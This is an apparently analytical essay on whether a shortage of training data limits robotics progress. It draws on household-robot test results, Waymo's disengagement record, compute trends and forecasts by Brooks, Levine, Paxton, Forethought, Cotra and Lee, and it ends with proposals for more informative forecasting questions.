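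| Significant limits in the laboratory | Cleaning a kitchen | Different robots for dishes and worktops | No robot does the whole job |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Taking out the trash | A one-armed robot that carries a bag out by lift | Removing and closing the bag |
| Early research | Assembling furniture | A robot that holds planks in position | A person does all the screwing |
| Early research | Cooking simple meals | Grilled meat, a sandwich | Whole recipes, and learning new ones |

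Rivière and Denain conclude that the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. Most of the demonstrations they found showed a robot trained for one task in one setting. Such a robot can work in a warehouse because the owner can arrange the building around it, but in a home it would need retraining whenever someone bought new pans.

They consider speed a smaller problem because a robot can work 20 hours a day, although robots typically take three to ten times as long as people. That argument is stronger for faster robots. In 20 hours, a robot that takes three times as long as a person does nearly seven hours of human work, while one that takes ten times as long does two.

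Poor transfer could mean either that robots need recordings from far more places or that developers have yet to find a training method that gets more out of the recordings they have. One result in the review suggests that companies may be able to afford the necessary variety, at least for simple jobs. Physical Intelligence trained its tidying robot on data from around 104 homes, and in unfamiliar homes it performed almost as well as a model trained in the test homes. Precise work looks harder. A Google DeepMind robot succeeded 70 per cent of the time at an easy version of lacing a shoe after training on 2,000 demonstrations, but only 40 per cent of the time at a messier version after training on 3,000.

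### Progress since February

Robotics doesn't meet the definition of a stall in late 2026. Generalist's robots went from 64 to 99 per cent on the same three tasks in five months, and NVIDIA's GR00T 2 averaged 40 per cent on 50 tasks that its robot had never done, without demonstrations. Rivière and Denain seldom found the kind of transfer that NVIDIA reported. But both companies designed their own tests, which barely overlap with the 14 tasks rated in February. GEN-1's run of 86 T-shirts covers only one garment in the laundry task. The robot that Ma and colleagues tested never plugged in a cable without demonstrations, so its results don't justify a higher rating for the PC task. Measuring the change since February would require rating the same 14 tasks again.

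Rodney Brooks has kept a rougher kind of fixed test since January 2018, when he published dated predictions and promised to score them every year. In mid-2026, he reported in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that he saw no real visible progress on two of them: a robot that helps elderly people wash and get out of bed, and one that carries a package from a van to inside the front door. He also knew of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around almost any American home.

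Brooks says that the money for basic research on elder care never came, so that case doesn't meet the spending half of the definition, even though more than eight years without progress looks like a stall. Brooks has also long doubted humanoids and is grading his own predictions, so a second judge would help.

### Sales, spending and fears of a bubble

Total investment in robotics is a poor measure of spending on data. China's robot makers above a minimum size had revenue of more than 300 billion yuan in 2025. In the first half of 2026 their revenue was 165.5 billion yuan, 24.5 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Yicai's Chinese-language report of an official briefing. These totals cover the whole industry, and most industrial robots still follow scripts or human operators, so revenue can grow quickly without any progress in robots that learn. The brokerage estimate of 2.1 billion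 yuan for robot training data in 2026 is well under 1 per cent of the industry's revenue for the year if the first-half pace continues.

At the same briefing, on 28 August, a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, warned against blind imitation and a herd-like rush into robotics. Global Times' *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026) reports that the agency also plans a system for collecting data from real robots, to relieve what it calls "data hunger". Chinese planners therefore seem worried about both too many robot companies and too little robot data. These worries are compatible, because a hundred companies with similar robots may still have little varied data between them. But the agency's belief in a data shortage is weak evidence that one exists, since robot makers who want subsidies have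 an incentive to encourage that belief.

Fears of a bubble are mostly about demand. Kynge (2026), in *Is China's humanoid robot industry a bubble?*, writes that the stock-market debut of Unitree, China's leading humanoid maker, has added to fears that Beijing's ambitions for robots exceed the demand for them. Executives at AgiBot were more confident. In China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), they called 2026 the first year of real deployment. A month earlier, China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) reported that prices were plummeting as production surged. Prices can fall because manufacturing has become cheaper or because robots are going unsold, and looking at who buys them can show which. Much of Leju's humanoid revenue came from data collectors, so part of the demand comes from the effort to make robots useful.

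Price alone could keep robots out of homes. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with over 90 per cent reliability would find a large market at around $20,000. An American household that pays a cleaner $175 a week would recover the $20,000 in a little over two years. At $130,000, the price they give for Figure's humanoid, it would take 14 years. An observer therefore couldn't tell from poor sales at that price whether scarce data was holding robots back.

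Brooks quotes a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* story that described billions of dollars flowing into humanoid start-ups in the United States while their founders tried to lower expectations. If investors lose patience and spending falls, progress may slow, but that would not count as a stall here, because investment would not be rising.

### Why robot developers leave computing power unused

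Robot developers could buy much more computing power. Epoch AI estimated how much was used to train 26 robot models that handle objects and had been tested in the real world, then fitted a trend to 14 that were among the largest of their time. In August 2025 that trend stood at about 2.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly 1 per cent of the trend for the largest AI models of any kind. The robot trend had been growing by a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2018, so spending on models was rising.

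The 1 per cent figure is generous to robotics because it includes the training of any language or vision model built into the robot model. The largest training run specific to robots used about 10²³ operations, less than a two-thousandth of the trend for the largest models. NVIDIA, Google and Meta appear in both groups, so access to computers can't be the obstacle. Epoch AI infers that something limits how effectively developers can use more computing power on robots, and considers scarce data a key constraint.

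A common form of scaling law shows why a shortage of data would have this effect:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Adding the size of the model, N, to the earlier formula gives error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where D is the amount of data, E is the floor, and A, B, α and β are constants. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both exponents are 0.3 and that an error of 0.10 consists of a floor of 0.02, another 0.02 because the model is too small, and 0.06 because it has too little data. Training a model a hundred times larger on the same data takes about a hundred times the computing power and lowers the error only to 0.085. Training the original model on ten times as much data takes ten times the computing power and lowers the error to 0.07. A developer who can't get the data therefore has little reason to buy the computers.

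The gap has other explanations. A robot has to react in a fraction of a second, which favours small models over large, slow ones such as GPT-6 Astra. FAI's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argues that small vision-language models are already good enough for the jobs they do inside robot systems, such as interpreting commands. A company that earns far more from language models than from robots might also use its computers for language models even if they would be useful for robotics.

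Epoch AI left out models for which it couldn't closely estimate the computing power used in training, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics. It also didn't count the computing power used for simulation and synthetic data. The largest of NVIDIA's Cosmos models, which supplied training data for GR00T N1, used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than the whole robot trend. Epoch AI blamed data partly because robotics experts did, so its conclusion isn't independent of their opinions.

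The gap could also vanish without any new robot data. Epoch AI counts all the computing power used to train any part of a model that affects the robot's actions. If developers put a model such as Astra in direct control of robots, robotics would immediately catch up with the largest models by this measure. Google's PaLM-SayCan, which used a large language model as one component, is already an outlier for that reason. It would be more useful to track the computing power used for robot-specific training alongside relevant robot hours. If that computing power grew a hundredfold while robot hours stayed flat, and success on a fixed test kept rising, a shortage of robot hours couldn't have been holding back progress.

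### Self-driving cars: missed dates, then a service

Self-driving cars disappointed for years before they became a commercial service open to the public. Car and technology companies spent an estimated $100 billion on them from 2010 to 2021, according to The Week's *Tech leaders promised we'd be riding in driverless vehicles by now*. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he says none has come true.

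In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) noted that belief in self-driving cars was collapsing and that companies were shutting down their projects. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, suspended its service late in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another vehicle. Early in 2024, the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) said the sceptics had been proved right in the end.

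Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, was already expanding. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by its own count its cars drove about 39 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. By September 2026 it was serving 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, about 50% more than a year earlier, according to state data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

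In the slow years, observers had one regular measure of reliability, the disengagement reports that California required from companies. A disengagement is an occasion when a test driver takes over from the software. The figures below come from Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning* (2017), a Claims Journal report (2018) and Waymo (2019).

| Year | Waymo's test miles in California | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Miles per disengagement |
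|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About 424,000 | 0.80 | About 1,240 |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 0.20 | About 5,130 |
| 2017 | 352,000 | 0.18 | 5,595 |
| 2018 | 1.2 million | 0.09 | 11,017 |

Reliability, measured by the distance driven between disengagements, improved almost ninefold in three years, while the dates executives had set passed. Someone who looked only at 2016 and 2017 would have seen a gain of 9 per cent and might have declared a stall, but the distance doubled the following year. There were only 63 disengagements in 2017, so chance alone could have moved that year's figure by more than 9 per cent.

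The measure has serious faults. Companies decide for themselves which events to report, and Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls disengagements a "messy statistic". The Robot Report quotes Waymo's complaint that the 2020 figures have limited value for judging its software or comparing companies. Cruise reported one disengagement per 28,520 miles that year, a far better rate than Waymo's in 2018, but General Motors closed the company four years later. A company's rate can also worsen when it moves its cars to harder streets, even if the software is improving.

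### What an observer in the slow years should have concluded

In early 2019, an observer could have ruled out a simple shortage of driving data at Waymo. The company's total on public roads had grown from four million miles to ten million in a single year, so mileage was keeping up with spending. But the company lacked experience of rare and dangerous situations. Its engineers built hundreds or thousands of variations on each disengagement in simulation, where the cars had covered more than seven billion miles by the end of 2018. If simulation helped as much as Waymo says, it is a good example of substituting simulated driving for real driving, although nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from it.

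The missed dates should have barely changed the observer's view of whether the technology would work. Executives tend to promise too much, so they were likely to miss their dates whether a useful service was five years away or thirty. The falling disengagement rate was more informative. If the observer thought the rate was twice as likely to halve in a year when a large driverless service was less than ten years away as when it was further off, seeing it halve would have moved even odds to 2 to 1 in favour of the earlier date.

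A rough forecast was also possible. If a driverless service needed one failure per million miles, a number chosen only for illustration, Waymo had to double its 2018 figure about six and a half times. At one doubling a year, it would have reached that target in mid-2025. That is close to when the service grew large, but the match is mostly luck, because the target is a guess and few disengagements would have ended in a crash. The calculation would still have been a better guide to the timing than the executives' promises or the talk of collapse.

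The sceptics were only partly wrong. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi would pick people up and drop them off anywhere they liked in a major American city before 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like one, eight years early by his own count, but he doesn't accept it as truly driverless because people in remote centres help the cars when they get stuck. In the third quarter of 2026 Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in California, or about once every 200 miles. The cars therefore needed far more human help than the executives promised in 2017, though still far less than a taxi driver provides.

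Technical success also hasn't yet made the spending look wise. In January 2026, Brooks put Waymo's annual revenue at about $350 million, roughly 0.35 per cent of the estimated $100 billion the industry had spent. An investor who lost money on Cruise could be right that the spending was unwise, even if an engineer was also right to expect driverless cars to work.

The number of rides is a misleading measure of Waymo's recent progress. California rides fell by 3 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, even though Waymo's cars drove 18 per cent more miles. Rides probably fell because of a pause in freeway trips from May to late July, after cars had entered construction zones. Between the same quarters, reported collisions fell from 291 to 201, and the rate per mile was the lowest in the seven quarters of comparable data.

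Cars had advantages that household robots lack. A person can drive a test car around a city at normal speed while it records, so each mile resembles the job the software will have to do. A car also has only a few controls, mainly steering, power and brakes, whereas a humanoid with hands has around 80 joints, according to Brooks. Rivière and Denain add that small errors matter less in moving around than in handling objects, and that simulations of moving around carry over more reliably to the real world. Waymo's history shows that missed dates don't rule out eventual success, but these differences make it a poor guide to how long robots will take.

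It also shows how long the gap can be between having a skill and being reliable at it. In February 2017 Waymo listed construction zones among the complex driving tasks its cars had learned to handle. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that six days later the state banned Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways, while they continued to give more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

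## How forecasters have used these signs

Rodney Brooks plans to go on scoring his January 2018 predictions until 2050. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. In mid-2026 the main ones about physical robots stood like this:

| Prediction | No earlier than | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A robot carries a package from a van to inside the front door | 2025 in a laboratory, 2028 in use | No plausible demonstration; 2028 scored as correct |
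| A robot helps elderly people with several physical tasks | 2028 | Scored as correct |
| A robot gets around almost any American home | 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as an expensive product, 2035 as an affordable one | No demonstration; product dates open |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030, and he hopes by 2040 | Open |

Brooks scored both 2028 dates about 18 months early.

A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is correct if the robot arrives in 2029, in 2080 or never. Brooks's good score therefore shows that the enthusiasts of 2018 expected too much too soon, but not that he can tell when a robot will arrive. He seems to treat the years as rough arrival dates himself, since he wrote that the 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots are "in real danger" for lack of a laboratory version, and a delay can't make a "no earlier than" prediction wrong. He also gives no probabilities,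 so nobody can check whether he was too confident.

In March 2025 Brooks added a prediction: "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He allows that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic. Without a test for "pathetic", he and his critics could look at the same robot in 2036 and both claim to have been right.

Brooks has openly reinterpreted some of his predictions. In January 2025 he introduced a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like something he had expected much later but fall short of what companies had promised. This lets him avoid counting Waymo's remotely assisted taxis as a miss. But he made another prediction easier to disprove. He had said that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and he now counts taxis with remote helpers as driverless for that prediction.

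None of Brooks's robot predictions is about data. If good robot hands went on sale in 2029, he would be wrong about the date, but the cause might be better sensors, better motors or more recordings. If the elder-care robot never arrives, he will blame a lack of research money and unsolved mechanical problems. Brooks also has a commercial interest, because his company Robust.AI sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for customers.

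### Levine's date for the flywheel

In September 2025, Sergey Levine gave a median estimate of five years for a robot that runs a household, which would mean 2030. He first said it would probably take under ten years if researchers were "a bit lucky" and everything went to plan, then reluctantly settled on five when Patel pressed him. If the five-year figure also assumes good luck, it is more optimistic than a true median.

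Levine prefers to watch for the start of what he calls a flywheel, when robots do work that people want done and learn from the experience. He hoped this would begin in one or two years, so by September 2027, but would commit only to less than ten years. This sign concerns data because the supply of robot data would grow with sales once the flywheel is working.

His description is too easy to satisfy. He asked for a robot competent enough to do something people care about for real customers. Ambi's parcel-sorting machines had already done that and had recorded 22 years of data, but the data did little for general-purpose robots. A stricter sign would be a model that improves at unfamiliar tasks because its robots have been doing paid work.

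Patel also asked why Physical Intelligence didn't hire a hundred times as many operators. Levine replied that the company didn't yet fully know which data would make robots more reliable, faster and better at handling rare situations, so it was holding back until it knew what to buy. This is evidence against a binding limit in the strict sense, at least at that company in 2025, because the company wasn't trying to buy as much data as sellers could supply. Levine didn't know how much data a general robot would eventually need, and as a co-founder he has an incentive to be optimistic.

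### Paxton's thousand robots

Anyone can change the inputs to Chris Paxton's estimate that 1,000 robots, helped by simulation and human video, could collect 2 trillion tokens in 0.7 years. It Can Think gives a single robot's recording time as 6,377 years when the inputs give 6,338, but this small error disappears once he rounds up to 70,000.

A larger problem is that Paxton later divides the waiting time by 100, although he budgets ten years of simulation and ten years of human video for each robot-year, or 21 years of data in total. Dividing by 100 is correct only if the sources make each other more useful. If a year of data from any source is worth one robot-year and the contributions add up, he should divide by 21, which makes the wait 3.3 years instead of 0.7. The longer wait fits better with his closing remark that the job would take "just a few years".

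His assumption about idle time was also optimistic. It implies a little over two useful hours per robot per day, whereas AgiBot's drinks station recorded about 36 minutes. At AgiBot's rate, the 3.3 years would become twelve. A company could cut that to a little over a year with 10,000 robots, if it could find enough varied work for them.

Only part of his plan has happened since then. Developers have mostly paid people to record themselves instead of building large fleets of robots. His original figures imply about 556,000 useful hours of robot data and ten times as much human video. Maxinsights alone now has nearly 2 million hours of video, over a third of the video total. NVIDIA trained GR00T 2 on 23,500 hours of teleoperation, about 4 per cent of the robot total.

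The target of 2 trillion tokens may be too high. At Paxton's rate of ten useful tokens a second, GEN-1's half a million hours come to 18 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the target, and that was enough for 99 per cent success on three tasks. Nobody knows how many tokens a robot would need to do most household jobs, so the estimate is most useful for showing which assumptions matter. It depends much more on the number of robots and the value of video than on the exact length of a year.

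### Forethought's four months

In September 2026 the research organisation Forethought published a forecast for the whole economy. Forethought argues that data shortages will slow the automation of work but not stop it, and divides the future into three phases.

In the first phase, AI systems improve until they match human AI researchers. Forethought concedes that missing data could delay this considerably, partly because few records show people exercising good research judgement. The second phase is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster. In the third phase, the resulting systems learn the other jobs in the economy.

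Forethought expects two data problems to slow the explosion. Today's models understand a technique such as the transformer, the network design behind most language models, because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. A technique that an AI system has just invented has no such literature, so the next model will understand it less well. The other problem is the quality of the data. Developers can now pay experts for better examples, but once models surpass the experts, the models will have to produce better examples themselves.

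According to Forethought, these data problems lengthen every step by about the same proportion, so progress still accelerates. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before. But the argument depends on that proportion staying constant. If the advances instead took 1.5, 2.5 and 5 times as long, they would take 18, 15 and 15 months, and the acceleration would almost vanish. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

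The forecast's best-known calculation is in its third phase. For each job, 1,000 people would record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, giving an AI system "300 years' worth of experience". The arithmetic is right, since 1,000 people times a third of a year is 333 person-years, but these are working years. At 2,000 hours each, they come to about 667,000 hours, or 76 years of round-the-clock experience.

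The data for a single job would be a third larger than GEN-1's whole pretraining set. Recording 1,000 different jobs at once would take a million people and produce about 167 million hours a month, roughly 370 times what Maxinsights can collect. Forethought acknowledges that this speed assumes the whole world works together.

A system that learned as efficiently as a person would not need all those hours. Someone who learns a trade in three years uses less than a hundredth of 333 years, so an AI system could be a hundred times less efficient and still have enough data. With today's methods, GEN-1 learned useful general skills from a similar number of hours, but it still needed about an hour of robot data for each simple task. The conclusion therefore depends on the explosion first producing a much better learning method. An apprentice also practises, feels the tools and gets corrected, and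 a head camera provides none of this.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect such a method. Humans show that efficient learning is possible. Models already learn quickly from examples in their short-term memory, and they might learn more from data they generate themselves. If these approaches failed, a huge number of AI researchers could search for new ones.

Sceptics reply that a method developed on digital tasks might fail in the physical world. Forethought answers that learning methods transfer well, unlike the networks they train. DeepMind's AlphaZero method learned both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go.

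AlphaZero only partly supports Forethought's argument. The method transferred, but it learned from millions of games against itself, which required only computing time. A robot can't practise a repair millions of times as easily. Forethought is also unsure how much more efficiently language models learn from their training data than they used to, and whether training from scratch will ever match a person.

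Companies might also refuse to share recordings of their work, since a competitor could buy the AI trained on them. Forethought thinks AI developers could pay companies enough to share the recordings, or train a private model for each company. It guesses that in competitive industries AI will learn to do most work within a year of the explosion.

The forecast has no calendar date, so it can't be proved wrong until the explosion begins. Forethought places the start at the point where a company's AI systems, working alone, would make as much research progress as its human researchers. Forethought's main claim would be wrong if, for example, two years after that point the best models needed only a tenth as much data as before to learn a new programming language, but just as many hours of demonstration to learn an unfamiliar physical job. That would mean the better learning method had not carried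 over to physical work.

An earlier check is how much teaching a robot needs to learn a whole job. GEN-1.5 learned short tasks from one demonstration 59 per cent of the time. Forethought's assumption will look more plausible if later versions learn an hour-long job from a few demonstrations, and less plausible if one-shot learning stays limited to short tasks such as opening jars.

### What Cotra and Lee would watch

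In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI systems could keep themselves running and growing without any people. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

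Their interviewer asked what they would look for in the next two or three years. Cotra wants to know whether anybody could build a good robot hand for $100 million, and she would track the quality of hands and the number of humanoids produced. If general-purpose robot models stopped improving, she would expect a longer wait. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their abilities, their cost and how easily owners can repair them. He would take rapid growth in their numbers as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good.

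Naming these signs in advance is good practice, but neither forecaster said how much change would be enough. The signs also give little evidence for one view of data over the other. Cotra thinks robots' brains are a bigger problem than their bodies. Like Forethought, she expects more efficient learning to help fix this, but she can't tell from the number of humanoids whether that is happening.

Lee's caution comes partly from a forecast that went wrong. Six years earlier, he had watched Starship's small delivery robots on a university campus and written that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company grew a lot, but the robots didn't become common. Lee can't say exactly why. He suspects reliability, repairs and thin profits, and doesn't list a shortage of training data among the possible causes.

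### What forecasting platforms ask

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has one question close to the dispute over data. *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* is about a robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs under $20,000. In July 2026, 112 forecasters together gave it a 74 per cent chance. On a page that Metaculus opened in 2024, the forecast for the same question was 41.9 per cent in October 2025.

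The odds rose about fourfold in nine months, which is how much they should rise after evidence that is four times as likely if the robot arrives as if it doesn't. Some of the rise may come from new participants, because only about 70 people had answered in October. Metaculus also lists the uncertain wording of the resolution criteria as a factor that makes "yes" more likely, so some forecasters apparently expect a generous reading of "learning new tasks via video".

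Forecasts for household robots are less hopeful. In October 2025, a Metaculus page from 2024 gave August 2032 as the median date for a reliable and general one, with the middle half of the forecast between April 2029 and June 2038. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, traders can bet on *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?* The market requires credible public evidence of a robot that does household chores with high reliability. Copies of the market page show a chance of 67 per cent in January 2025 and 49 per cent in December.

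The Metaculus forecast implies a little over a 25% chance that such a robot will exist before 2030. Two groups of forecasters therefore differed by about 20 percentage points on nearly the same question. Neither number is much evidence of whether scarce data is holding back robotics, because the robot could arrive through more teleoperation, cheap human video or better hands.

Other questions are about sales and prices. In Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), only 23 forecasters contributed to the estimate that 3.47 million humanoids will be sold for domestic tasks before 2031. If the household-robot forecast is also right, most of those robots will reach homes before a reliable one exists. That could happen if buyers want toys or machines that a remote operator helps steer. In Metaculus' *When will a general purpose robotic manipulator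 be available*, 32 forecasters expect the first general-purpose robotic arm under $1,000 in December 2031. Cheap arms would help researchers collect data, but their price depends mostly on motors and factories.

Some forecasting questions require only one successful demonstration. For example, one of Metaculus's definitions of general AI, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, requires a robot that can assemble a detailed model of a 1979 Ferrari from written instructions. A robot that succeeded only 5 per cent of the time would have a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. GR00T 2's test of three toys, with 100 attempts at each, is much more informative.

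The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives general AI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it comes, expects it in 2050. But the definition covers only non-physical work, so it could be met even if robots still couldn't handle simple objects. The result also depends on whether most of the panel agrees that such AI exists, so it is a forecast of expert opinion.

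In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers discuss an error involving a question that asked panellists to predict other people's judgements. The institute revised its report. *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interview by Reynolds, covers a question about automation in the physical world, namely what share of American ride-hailing trips driverless cars will provide. That share is easy to count, but it partly depends on permits, prices and the supply of cars.

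The same panel also answered a question about software that had a better format. In spring 2026, panellists forecast how long a software task an AI model would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. The starting value was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, a model reached 3.1 hours. Because the question had a fixed test and a known starting value, forecasters could see within weeks that they had probably expected too little progress.

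### Conditional trees

The institute uses conditional trees, in which each probability depends on earlier answers, to find questions worth asking. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. An interviewer starts with a distant outcome and asks an expert which earlier events would most change their forecast of it. The expert then gives the probability of each event, and the probability of the outcome with and without it. Events that would hardly change the forecast drop out.

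A simple way to rank the questions is by the average change in belief that an answer would bring:

expected change = P(yes) × |belief after yes − belief now| + P(no) × |belief after no − belief now|

The table applies this to a reader who initially gives the substitution view a 50 per cent probability. All the probabilities are invented, and the first row reuses those from the earlier likelihood-ratio example.

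| Question | Chance of yes if substitution is true | Chance of yes if the data wall is true | Belief after yes | Belief after no | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a leading developer halve its robot hours without losing performance? | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% | 15 points |
| Do a million humanoids sell for home use? | 35% | 30% | 54% | 48% | 2.5 points |
| Does a robot trained on no robot data pass a test in 100 unfamiliar homes? | 20% | 2% | 91% | 45% | 9 points |

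The question about robot hours is the best single choice for a forecaster, because either answer would change the forecast a fair amount. The question about 100 homes is the best second choice. It has the highest likelihood ratio, at 10, but the answer will probably be no, which would change the forecast little.

The Forecasting Research Institute worked with 21 AI experts between May 2022 and October 2023 to apply its method to the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters then estimated how informative each question would be. The institute reports that questions from the trees that resolve in 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put ten of the questions to the public.

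Only eight superforecasters made the comparison, so "nine times" is a rough figure. It also measures how much they expected to change their minds, which may differ from how much they would if the event happened. Even so, it suggests that the questions people most enjoy answering are a poor guide to the ones that would settle an argument.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a related project in which people who disagreed chose the questions together. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. They looked for events before 2030 that would change their beliefs the most. Goldberg and Levine could do the same for robot data, so that neither could choose only questions that suit him.

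### Forecasts from investors

Investors have an obvious reason to predict growth. In Bessemer Venture Partners' *Bessemer Predicts* (2026), one of the firm's partners expects 100,000 times as many robots within 10 to 20 years, but doesn't specify the starting number. Paxton counts more than four million industrial robots in factories in 2023, which would mean a forecast of more than 400 billion robots, or about 50 for every person. If the partner was instead counting from the thousand or so humanoids that existed in 2025, the forecast would be about 100 million, which is far more plausible.

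Bessemer also predicts no robotics bubble and argues that too little money is going into the industry. It has invested in at least ten robotics companies, including Waymo. It quotes founders including the heads of two companies in its portfolio, Voxel51 and Foxglove, who both praise good robot data in almost the same words. Such companies would benefit if customers believed that data was the main problem.

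Bessemer's forecast that the industry will spend over $3 billion on robot data in two years is easier to check. The firm concludes that capital will protect the leading companies from competitors. But if capital is enough to buy the data, then data is an expensive input rather than a binding limit. That expense is a good reason for a start-up to raise money from investors.

Bessemer also quotes one founder who says robotics' breakthrough is coming faster than most people realise and another who says general-purpose robots are at least five years away. It concludes that both are right, because one is describing the path and the other the distance, but that interpretation is compatible with almost any date.

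### How often the question was about data

Brooks, Levine, Cotra, Lee and Bessemer each named an event or trend to watch. Paxton and Forethought set out their assumptions instead, which is useful but leaves readers to work out what would prove them wrong. Brooks and Levine gave years for their signs, and Bessemer set a two-year limit on its forecast of data spending. Bessemer also gave a figure for performance, the 99.9 per cent reliability it thinks commercial use requires, but it didn't specify a task or a date.

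Brooks is the only forecaster who has clearly reinterpreted a prediction after the event, partly because he has been making forecasts for more than eight years, while most of the other forecasts are less than two years old. He explains each change, so readers can disagree with it.

The platforms do worse on relevance. Of ten robot questions on Metaculus, Manifold and the institute's panel, six are about sales, production, prices or the number of trips. They include whether Tesla would mass-produce humanoids by the end of 2027, which was given an 18 per cent chance in October 2025, and whether China would do so by the end of 2025. Three more are about an ability or a demonstration, such as building with LEGO as well as a kindergartner. Only the question about learning from video concerns data, and it doesn't cover how much robot data the model used. Ten questions are a small sample, but the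 pattern is easy to explain, because companies announce sales and publish videos but few reveal their training hours.

### Rewriting a weak question

The Metaculus question about a $20,000 robot could have a "yes" answer under either view of data. A developer might train a model on 100,000 hours of teleoperation, teach it one extra task from a video and sell it cheaply. Suppose the chance of a yes is 80 per cent if the substitution view is true and 65 per cent if the data-wall view is true. The answer would then move a reader at even odds by an average of 7.5 points. A better version would drop the price and fix the amount of robot data:

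> Will an independent laboratory report by 31 December 2028 that a single robot policy succeeded in at least 80 per cent of 400 attempts at 20 household tasks, in homes absent from its training data? The policy must have been trained without robot demonstrations of those tasks and on no more than 12,000 hours of robot data in total.

The limit of 12,000 hours is about half of GR00T 2's teleoperation hours, and a success rate of 80 per cent is twice its average on tasks without demonstrations. The laboratory should publish the tasks and time limits beforehand, and nobody may steer the robot during the test. A skilled teleoperator should first complete every task with the same robot, to rule out faulty hardware.

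If the chance of a yes is 40 per cent under the substitution view and 10 per cent under the data-wall view, a yes would raise the same reader's probability of substitution from 50 to 80 per cent, and a no would lower it to 40. The average change would be 15 points, twice as much as for the original.

The question also needs a rule that the organisers will cancel it if a robot passes the test but its developer won't reveal the training hours. Counting that result as a no would favour the data-wall view merely because the developer kept its records private.
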